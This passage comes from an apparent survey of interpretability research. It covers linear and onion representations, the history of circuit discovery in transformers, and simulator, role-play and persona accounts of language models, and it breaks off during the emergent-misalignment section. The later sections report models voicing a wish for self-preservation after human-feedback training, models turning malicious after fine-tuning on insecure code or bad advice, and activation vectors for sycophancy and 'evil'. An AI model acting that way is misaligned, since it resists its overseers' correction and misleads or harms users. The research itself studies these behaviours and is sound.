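The sign of h gives the first token. But the second token is 1 when h is 3 or −1, and −1 when h is 1 or −3, so no single cut-off on h separates the two cases. To read the second token, one has to work out the first, subtract its contribution and look at what remains. Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion, with layers that one has to peel off in order. The contributions are still added together, but a longer vector means an earlier token instead of a stronger feature.

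The onion code is a counterexample to the claim that networks always use linear representations, though it comes from small networks on an artificial task. Networks with 48 or 64 units learned only the onion code. Those with 128 or more learned to store each position in its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, although Csordás and colleagues found that this was also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. Large language models may have less need for such codes, but typical intervention methods change only linear representations, so researchers could easily miss one.

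### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind raised a broader objection in the 2024 essay on the "strong" feature hypothesis. He thought there was good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some features are directions. The strong version says that all features are directions. Finding more directions does little to support it, because researchers have mostly used methods that find directions.

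Smith mainly argued that a system can know something without having an internal variable for it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it has searched many continuations. It will have a variable for the chosen move, but perhaps none for the reason that move is better. A collection of habits might also lead a network to follow the rule for how a knight moves, without any feature that represents the rule.

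Allowing features to have several dimensions does not answer this objection, because a circle is as explicit a representation as a line. The objection matters most for the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. If a model pursued a goal tacitly, even a complete list of its features might not include the goal. The objection matters less for a search for particular features, which assumes only the weak version. Smith did not demonstrate such tacit knowledge in a language model. A failed search for a feature would be poor evidence of it, because the feature might exist in a form the search missed.

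### Relations between features

Even if every feature were a direction, a sum of directions would leave out how the features are related. Suppose a picture contains a red cube and a blue egg. If a layer represents it by adding vectors for red, cube, blue and egg, a picture of a blue cube and a red egg gets the same sum. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue that an account based on feature vectors is incomplete unless it explains how networks represent such relations, if they do, and survey several proposed mechanisms.

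The mechanism affects what a search for features finds. A network could use one set of vectors for the object on the left and another for the one on the right. The two pictures would then have different sums, but an autoencoder might return two "red" latents that respond to the same colour. A researcher who did not suspect a relation could mistake them for duplicates or for two shades of red. A transformer can also keep objects apart by storing them at different tokens, so the problem matters most when one vector has to represent a whole scene or sentence.

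Researchers have tested relations between facts more directly. Lee and colleagues describe how Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether one linear map could turn a model's representation of a subject into that of the related object, such as France into Paris. The map worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can recall both kinds of fact well, so a model may recall the facts in a relation without representing the relation linearly.

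### Manifolds and a hypothesis that could fail

By 2025, researchers had reported more curved representations. Lee and colleagues list spirals that represent the numbers in two-digit addition in three models, and the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. They class these spirals, along with the circle of weekdays, as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Under Olah's definition, a circle or spiral need not be a counterexample. Two years after the reply, researchers still had not agreed on what "linear" meant, so the same result could count for or against the hypothesis.

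The phrase had meanwhile become common. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Nearly 40 of the works in their survey use the hypothesis to justify a method such as probing or steering. Six report counterexamples, and only one, the study by Merullo and colleagues, investigates when the hypothesis holds. Lee and colleagues say that most papers implicitly rely on the weak version, which no counterexample can refute because it claims only that some features are single directions.

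Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether they mean that a linear map can recover the feature or that the model uses it. A claim this specific can be shown to be false. It also makes the choice of labels explicit, which matters for weekdays as much as for Othello. A linear map from the circle cannot exactly recover the weekday as a number from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, but it can recover the weekday as a pair of coordinates on the circle, and Engels and colleagues fitted such a map.

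Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a separate hypothesis. A researcher who finds a meaningful direction would also check whether a larger subspace, or a smaller part of the network, explains the behaviour better. They cite a 2026 study in which separately trained autoencoders learned different features, but the features occupied the same subspaces. A circle would produce this result if each autoencoder divided it at different points, but so would any other subspace with no preferred axes.

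## How circuits were redefined for language models, 2021 to 2026

*Zoom In* defined a circuit as a graph of features joined by weights. This definition suits image classifiers, where the weight between two neurons is the same for every image. In a transformer, the influence of one token on another also depends on attention, which the network recomputes for each text. Researchers studying language models therefore had to choose new parts for their circuits, and they did so several times, changing the meaning of "circuit" each time.

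### Two tables for each attention head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started with very small transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns a token's vector x into a "query" and W_K turns it into a "key". The better the query of token i matches the key of token j, the more attention i pays to j. W_V and W_O determine what the head then adds to the residual stream:

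score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

A_ij is the attention weight, computed from the scores by softmax, a function that makes them positive and add up to 1. The four matrices only act in pairs, so one can study the two products instead. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each product by the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, and called the results the head's QK circuit and OV circuit.

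Each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table shows how strongly one token attends to another, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

The tables explain some odd mistakes. To make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, a head in a one-layer model needs a QK table that makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and an OV table that makes "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". Neither table involves all three words, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes.

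A circuit in this sense belongs to an attention head and applies to any text, and researchers can compute it without first choosing a task. However, the account left out the MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness and explained that they had had much less success understanding MLPs.

### The induction head

Their main discovery was the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given the string A B … A, it predicts B. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it makes "ley" more likely.

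The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A before it and adds information about A to B's vector. In the next layer, the induction head compares the query of the latest A with the keys of earlier tokens. B's key now contains the information that A came before it, so it matches the query. The head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction.

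In a numerical example, A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and part of each token's vector is reserved for the token before it. In the string A B A, the reserved parts after the first layer are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last A has the query (1, 0), so its scores with the three tokens are 0, 1 and 0. If the head's weights multiply these scores by 5, softmax gives B e⁵/(e⁵ + 2), or about 99%, of the attention. Without the first head, B's vector would contain nothing about A for the query to match.

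Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended as predicted. They also examined the weights. If a head copies tokens, its OV circuit should turn many combinations of tokens into positive multiples of themselves. These multiples are the eigenvalues of the circuit's matrix. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching.

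Elhage and colleagues warned that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own score by 1. The test on random tokens strengthens the case for copying because it does not depend on eigenvalues.

### The heads that one task needs

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, started from a task instead of an attention head. They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They defined a circuit as the part of the computational graph responsible for such a behaviour. They noted that this was coarser than the 2020 definition because the nodes were whole components, not features.

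They measured the model's performance by the difference between its raw scores, or logits, for the two names. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

To find the heads responsible, they ran the same sentence with three unrelated names and copied a head's activity from that run into the original one, but only along chosen paths. If the logit difference fell sharply, the path mattered. They began with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

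| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | Make the name movers attend less to "John" (S stands for subject) |
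| Name mover | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The induction heads' output here marks where the first "John" is, instead of predicting the token that came after it, which is the role Elhage and colleagues described. So a label that describes a head correctly in one setting can be misleading in another.

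Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The backup heads made it hard to know whether they had found the whole circuit, so they proposed three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit with everything outside it knocked out, and K any set of heads in the circuit.

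- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after the same damage, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K.
- **Minimality:** every head matters, meaning that for each one there is some K such that removing the head as well as K changes the circuit's performance.

The completeness test detects when a proposed circuit omits a duplicate. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either is enough for a logit difference of 3. One of them alone is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing all its components from both the circuit and the model leaves a logit difference of 0 for the circuit and 3 for the model.

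The 26 heads scored 0.46 below the model, recovering 87% of its performance. Each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original for at least one choice of K. The circuit also seemed complete when Wang and colleagues picked K at random or removed one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging K, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, close to the model's original score of 3.56.

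A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, although it was clearly less complete. Faithfulness is therefore a poor measure of completeness, and the 87% faithfulness score that later researchers often quoted is little evidence that the larger circuit was complete.

Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name should make it choose wrongly more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

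The explanation again left out the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads can do the task only when the MLPs run normally.

### Pruning edges automatically

Finding such circuits by hand was slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the usual procedure as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with a set of prompts and a score. They decide what counts as a part of the network, such as a head or a neuron. Then they patch activations to remove as many connections as possible. The paper introduced an algorithm called ACDC to automate the patching.

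ACDC starts with the whole graph, G, and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the behaviour, and measures how far the predictions of the remaining graph, H, move from the model's. It deletes the edge for good if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

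One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", after which GPT-2 Small favours numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it tried to preserve the logit difference, because those heads reduce the difference and removing them scored as an improvement. When it used KL divergence as its score, it found them only at very low thresholds.

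The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the circuit it finds. Suppose two edges carry the same information, so that removing either one increases the divergence by 0.01 and removing both increases it by 2. With τ at 0.05, ACDC deletes whichever edge it reaches first and keeps the other, so the result looks like a single necessary path. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

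They also tested their algorithm by comparing its results with circuits found by hand, while warning that those circuits probably contained unnecessary edges and lacked some important ones. An algorithm could therefore score well on this test by reproducing the errors in those circuits.

### How the ablation changes the circuit

ACDC removed an edge by substituting activations from a corrupted prompt, which was only one of the methods in use. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method throughout. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with different methods. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher faithfulness scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Replacing activations with those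 from a single corrupted prompt, instead of with an average, generally gave lower scores.

The order of averaging and dividing also changed a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average difference. But calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the differences first. Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

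Miller and colleagues also tested ACDC on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another prompt. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had searched using activations from corrupted prompts but compared the results with a reference circuit suited to setting activations to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement method for the search and the reference circuit, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly.

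A circuit depends on the ablation used to find it, but that does not make it arbitrary. An ablation compares the model with an altered version of itself, and different alterations test for different things. For the indirect-object task, setting activations to zero tests for everything needed to produce "Mary", including whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps that part intact and tests only how the model chooses between names. It is a mistake to report "the circuit for indirect objects" without specifying the ablation.

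### Statistical tests and rival circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely published circuits match an ideal defined by three criteria. Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Independence means that the model's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to its original performance. Minimality means that every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge added at random.

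| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Larger number | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits for indirect objects and larger numbers were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model, so the failures do not mean that researchers had picked out meaningless parts. But removing about 20% of the edges from the first circuit, or half from the second, had little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found the indirect-object circuit minimal because they used a different test. They tested heads after removing other heads of their choosing, whereas Shi and colleagues tested edges in the intact circuit.

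The induction and documentation circuits came from toy transformers, whose small size may partly explain the circuits' better results. Shi and colleagues also did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference, so passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it.

None of these tests checks whether a different circuit would have done equally well. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively on simple logical functions. They found that many different subgraphs could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single subgraph could have several interpretations. Large language models might be less ambiguous because they must handle far more varied inputs, but nobody can search them exhaustively to find out.

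Wang and colleagues described backup heads and the problem of duplicate circuits in 2022, so the idea that a task could have more than one circuit was available from the start. Researchers' habit of saying "the circuit" for a task probably made finding a single circuit seem the natural goal, and treating hand-found circuits as the correct answers reinforced this. In *What is a circuit?*, an online exchange about the term, someone asks how crisp the circuits in networks are, and the reply is "Generally, not crisp," with a pointer to ACDC.

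### A graph for a single prompt

An attention head can have many unrelated functions, so it is a coarse unit for a circuit. Once sparse autoencoders provided smaller units, researchers returned to the 2020 idea of circuits as connected features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, did this with attribution graphs, each of which describes how a model produces one token on one prompt.

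They first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, a latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_(k→ℓ) a_k

Here a_k contains the activations of the latents at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of varied prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

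To study a particular prompt, they added an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fixed the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, using the values from the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the latents are right.

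With attention fixed, the effect of one latent on another is linear. The edge from latent s to latent t is

edge = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the total weight of the paths between them. The edges into a latent add up to its value before its threshold. For example, if a latent receives 3 from one latent, −1 from another and 0.5 from an error term, its value is 2.5. Nobody can trace the 0.5 any further back, because error terms have no incoming edges. The researchers then pruned the graph, which typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

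The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The last-digit path included a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The two paths combined to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6" in the real model, it answered 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6.

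Such interventions are necessary because the replacement model may reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. Across many pairs of latents, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. Predictions of an intervention's effects were much less accurate many layers later. Error terms sometimes hid the mechanism entirely. When the model refused a request for malware written with garbled spelling and capitals, the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms.

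### The attention that the graphs left out

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges linear but leaves those weights unexplained. In the terms of 2021, the graphs include the OV circuits and leave out the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated this omission with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the defining behavior of an induction head. They conceded that one could see this as a regression from the earlier work.

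The researchers knew that their attribution graphs did not explain attention scores, and the obstacle was technical. An attention score depends on a query and a key together, so explaining it means assigning credit to pairs of latents. With about a hundred active latents on each token, a single score involves some 10,000 pairs. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to include attributions to these pairs.

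In a July 2025 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah restated the 2021 framework in terms of features. For a feature X, he wrote prev(X) for "the previous token had X" and say(X) for a feature that makes the model produce something with X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head's QK circuit matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X). In the string A B … A, the previous-token head gives B the feature prev(A), the last A matches it, and the induction head turns B into say(B).

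Olah explained that the group relied on eigenvalues in 2021 because it had no way to extract features from superposition. In small models, the vectors for input tokens serve roughly as features X, and the vectors for output tokens serve roughly as say(X). A head that turns each X into its own say(X) therefore has a nearly diagonal table with positive eigenvalues.

The retelling treats the eigenvalues as a consequence of the circuit rather than a description of it. It also no longer ties the circuit to particular tokens. X could be "a surname" or "a French word", which would let an induction head continue a pattern that resembles an earlier one without repeating it. But the note is an informal sketch and reports no new experiment. Researchers could test it by checking whether a head's OV matrix turns the directions of known latents for X into those for say(X).

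### Back to neurons and weights

Circuits made of latents have the same problems as the latents themselves. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a latent that was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "during", but found none. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers had to group related latents by hand before they could make sense of the graphs.

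Neurons are part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues included them as a baseline, ignoring weak activations, and found them substantially worse than transcoder latents on every measure, though they still thought neurons could give useful insights. In late 2025, however, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, used a better attribution method and found that circuits of MLP neurons could be about as small as circuits of autoencoder latents. On a subject-verb agreement test, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice. If this holds more widely, neurons' poor reputation came partly from how researchers had measured their influence.

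OpenAI researchers changed the model instead. In November 2025, they described transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. On simple programming tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were much smaller than in ordinary transformers of similar ability, and people could follow them by hand. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design. The work shows that a network can be trained to have readable circuits, but it doesn't show that existing models have them.

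In early 2025, researchers introduced parameter decomposition, which defines the parts of a circuit by splitting a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The method looks for a split in which the network needs only a few components to process each input. A component can extend over several layers, so it need not correspond to any neuron or direction. Researchers first demonstrated the method on toy models for which they already knew the correct split.

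### What the choice of single tasks left out

The 2021 tables covered every input to a head, whereas task circuits covered only the inputs for a chosen task. Conmy and colleagues justified the narrower scope on practical grounds. Researchers had explained some small networks on all their training inputs, but doing the same for a language model was intractable, and a clearly defined task was easier to interpret than a mixture of tasks. The definition of a circuit was more a result of this constraint than a cause of it.

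A task circuit describes what a head does on one kind of sentence, so a head labeled a "name mover" may have many other functions. A collection of these circuits also doesn't show how they share parts or interfere with each other when a text involves several at once. Averaging over similar prompts hides whatever those prompts have in common, such as the computation that leads the model to produce a name.

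The scoring favours behaviours with one correct next token and an obvious corrupted version of the prompt. Writing a story or carrying out a long plan has neither. Attribution graphs removed the need for a template of similar sentences, but each graph covers a single prompt and usually a single token of the answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the older task of identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and partly because there were earlier circuits to compare with.

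## From simulacra to personas, 2022 to 2026

The word "simulacrum" came into use as part of an attempt to explain how the same model can write as a physicist in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in the next. A circuit for indirect objects explains how a model picks a name, but not how it can write as such different characters.

### A law of physics for text

In September 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a writer who uses the name janus published "Simulators", an essay about GPT-3 and similar models, on the forum LessWrong. These models had learned only to predict the next token of human text. To write with such a model, a program samples a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats.

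Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the text to the things those laws govern. Janus called the model the simulator, and the people and objects in the text simulacra. A failed exam is evidence about the student, not about the laws of physics, even though those laws govern how the student's pen moves. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character that the prompt set up, but only weak evidence about what the model could do with another prompt.

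"Simulacrum" is Latin for a likeness, and the essay quotes *Simulacra and Simulation* by the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. According to janus, the word "simulator" came naturally after many hours of using GPT-3.

Janus wanted the new words to replace older categories of AI, mainly agent, oracle and tool. An agent acts to achieve a goal, but GPT-3 could write characters with opposite goals, and could just as easily write a character failing. An oracle gives true answers, but GPT-3's training rewarded matching what people write, including their mistakes. A tool is built for a particular task, and GPT-3 was not.

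Janus also argued that prediction training gives a model no reason to form goals about the effects of its output. During that training, nobody samples the output or acts on it, so the model has no effects to learn from. This was a claim about the model's internals, but janus based it on the training method and experience with prompts, not on measurements of activations.

### Beliefs that belong to an author

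Three months later, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) drew a similar distinction in a form that experiments could test. It claimed that a language model predicting text sometimes infers a rough, partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then affects what the model predicts.

To illustrate them, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes the statements in set A, another believes those in set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they conflict. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each by a single author, and trained a small recurrent network on them without revealing who wrote which. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fit an A author, 33% fit a B author and 36% fit only the third type. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type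 of author with 98% accuracy.

No reader could do much better, if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. An author who believes everything will pick all five statements from the same set one time in 16, and the article will then look as if an A or B author wrote it. Such articles make up 1/3 × 1/16, or about 2%, of the total.

Andreas also set the network's starting activations to their average over A articles. The network then wrote as an A author 89% of the time. So the activations both encoded the author and influenced the text. In Andreas's view, the beliefs about the encyclopedia's world belong to the authors the network models, and the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs about that world because the articles contradict one another.

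The evidence from larger models was less direct. Andreas cited the sentiment neuron as a representation of a reviewer's intention. Another example came from Belinda Li and colleagues, who in 2021 used linear probes to read the states of objects in text adventures and laboratory instructions, with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model stopped writing instructions to pour from it. This is good evidence that the model tracks the beaker's state, but not enough to show that it models someone's beliefs about the beaker, because the narrator's beliefs rarely differ from the facts in these texts.

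Andreas's example of a modelled desire used only prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet often get wrong, a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions.

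### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described chatbots as playing characters, so that words such as "believes" and "wants" could be used for them without being taken literally. In the simple version of this account, the chatbot plays one character. In the fuller version, it maintains many possible characters with different probabilities, and the conversation gradually rules some of them out. They called this a superposition of simulacra, which is unrelated to the sense of "superposition" in which features share a layer's dimensions.

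Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object commits to it, but a chatbot that has only the visible text to work from just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot may name an apple, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a cherry. Both fit the earlier answers, but a chatbot that had settled on an object would name the same one each time.

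Shanahan and colleagues proposed a similar test for false statements. A chatbot that is making something up will give varied answers when the user regenerates the reply. One whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions, as a sincere person with outdated information would. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also give any one buyer consistent answers, but comparing its answers to different buyers will reveal the deception, because it will mislead one about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows.

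The three accounts divide things up as follows:

| Account | What belongs to the model | What belongs to the character |
|---|---|---|
| Janus | A learned rule for continuing text | Goals, plans and knowledge, for as long as the text supports them |
| Andreas | Information about how beliefs and aims shape what people write | The beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Shanahan and colleagues | No beliefs, goals or agency, even simulated ones | The appearance of beliefs and goals |

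The two accounts also differ in whether evidence about activations could count against them. Andreas's claims require something in the activations that represents the author, so a series of failed probes and interventions would count against them. Shanahan and colleagues offered a vocabulary for describing behaviour and explicitly took no position on whether a model represents its simulacra internally, so a result about activations could neither support nor refute their account.

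### Objections to the simulator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, objected that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes. To predict them from the product, a model has to factor it, so imitating the writer's steps will not help. A critical review of "Simulators" made the same point and concluded that GPT-4 probably solves many problems directly, without simulating whoever wrote the text.

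Defenders replied that the simulation is in the text, which develops step by step, while the model supplies the rule for the next step. The model therefore need not contain a miniature of the writer. This answers the objection but makes the claim much weaker. A table of which words tend to follow which, sampled one word at a time, is also a simulator in this sense, and no measurement of a network's activations could show that the network isn't one. Janus later wrote that the essay had mostly stated obvious and uncontroversial things, but the argument that the model has no goals of its own is neither obvious nor uncontroversial.

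The essayist Gwern Branwen had suggested thinking of GPT-3 as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus replied that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, and should resist being switched off, since it could not play roles afterwards. Janus had seen no evidence of either behavior. The two descriptions therefore make different predictions, but nobody in the exchange proposed an experiment.

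Janus's essay was wrong about the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to act by predicting sequences of actions. Janus had cited it as proof that a predictor can far outperform the behaviour in its training data. A researcher who had tested it on simulated robots replied that with random training data it reached only 4% of the performance it reached with expert data.

### Training after prediction

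The simulator vocabulary makes it natural to ask which character is speaking and how the prompt selected it. Those questions suit a model that has learned only to predict text. ChatGPT and its successors also go through post-training, in which developers sample the model's answers and reinforce the ones they prefer. The model's output now affects what it learns, so janus's main reason for expecting the model to have no goals no longer applies.

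People who used the vocabulary knew this. Janus listed the effect of such training as a topic for later, and told a reader who thought it deserved more attention that research was under way. Shanahan and colleagues limited their paper to models before post-training, and conceded that after it the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down".

But the vocabulary also made it easy to answer awkward evidence. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that some training from human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. Shanahan and colleagues cited this result and still recommended describing the desire as role play. They had good reason not to take such statements at face value, but if a stated wish to survive counts as role play both before and after training, it can never be evidence that training has given the model a goal.

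### From a character to a direction

"Persona" was already an ordinary word for a chatbot's character. It came to mean something measurable when researchers began to look for traits in activations. The best-known method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a researcher describes a trait in words, and an automated process collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not. The persona vector is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second.

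If the averages for flattering and frank responses are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector v for flattery is (2, −1). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations h while it writes:

h ← h + αv

With α = 0.5, the point (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5). A negative α suppresses the trait. Researchers can also track the activations' value along v without changing them, to see whether a model is becoming more flattering during a conversation or a training run.

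*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found activation vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts, examples in the conversation and further training all shifted activations along these vectors. The "evil" vector could also be broken down into sparse autoencoder latents for things like insults and psychological manipulation, and these latents were active on examples of such behaviour in the pre-training text.

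A vector for "evil" represents a trait, though, not a particular villain. A simulacrum such as Holmes cannot be reduced to a single trait. The research agenda *A Case for Model Persona Research* uses the broader sense of "persona", loosely defining personas as "collections of correlated propensities". Under this definition, a persona no longer has to be a character in a story. It could be a tendency to flatter accompanied by a tendency to invent facts.

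Andreas immediately tested the 2022 claims on activations, but only in a toy network. An early test on a commercial assistant came 20 months after "Simulators", when Templeton and colleagues injected latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm into Claude 3 Sonnet. The same latents were active on training text in which people showed those traits. Persona vectors came almost three years after "Simulators", although they relied on an old technique, subtracting one average activation from another. The vocabulary may account for some of the delay, since it directed attention to prompts and transcripts. But outside researchers also had few good chat models with open weights before 2023, and the behaviour that prompted the largest study of personas was discovered only in 2025.

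### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on 6,000 examples of bad advice in any of several fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. They scored the models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, they compared each latent's average activation before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that produced the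 most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

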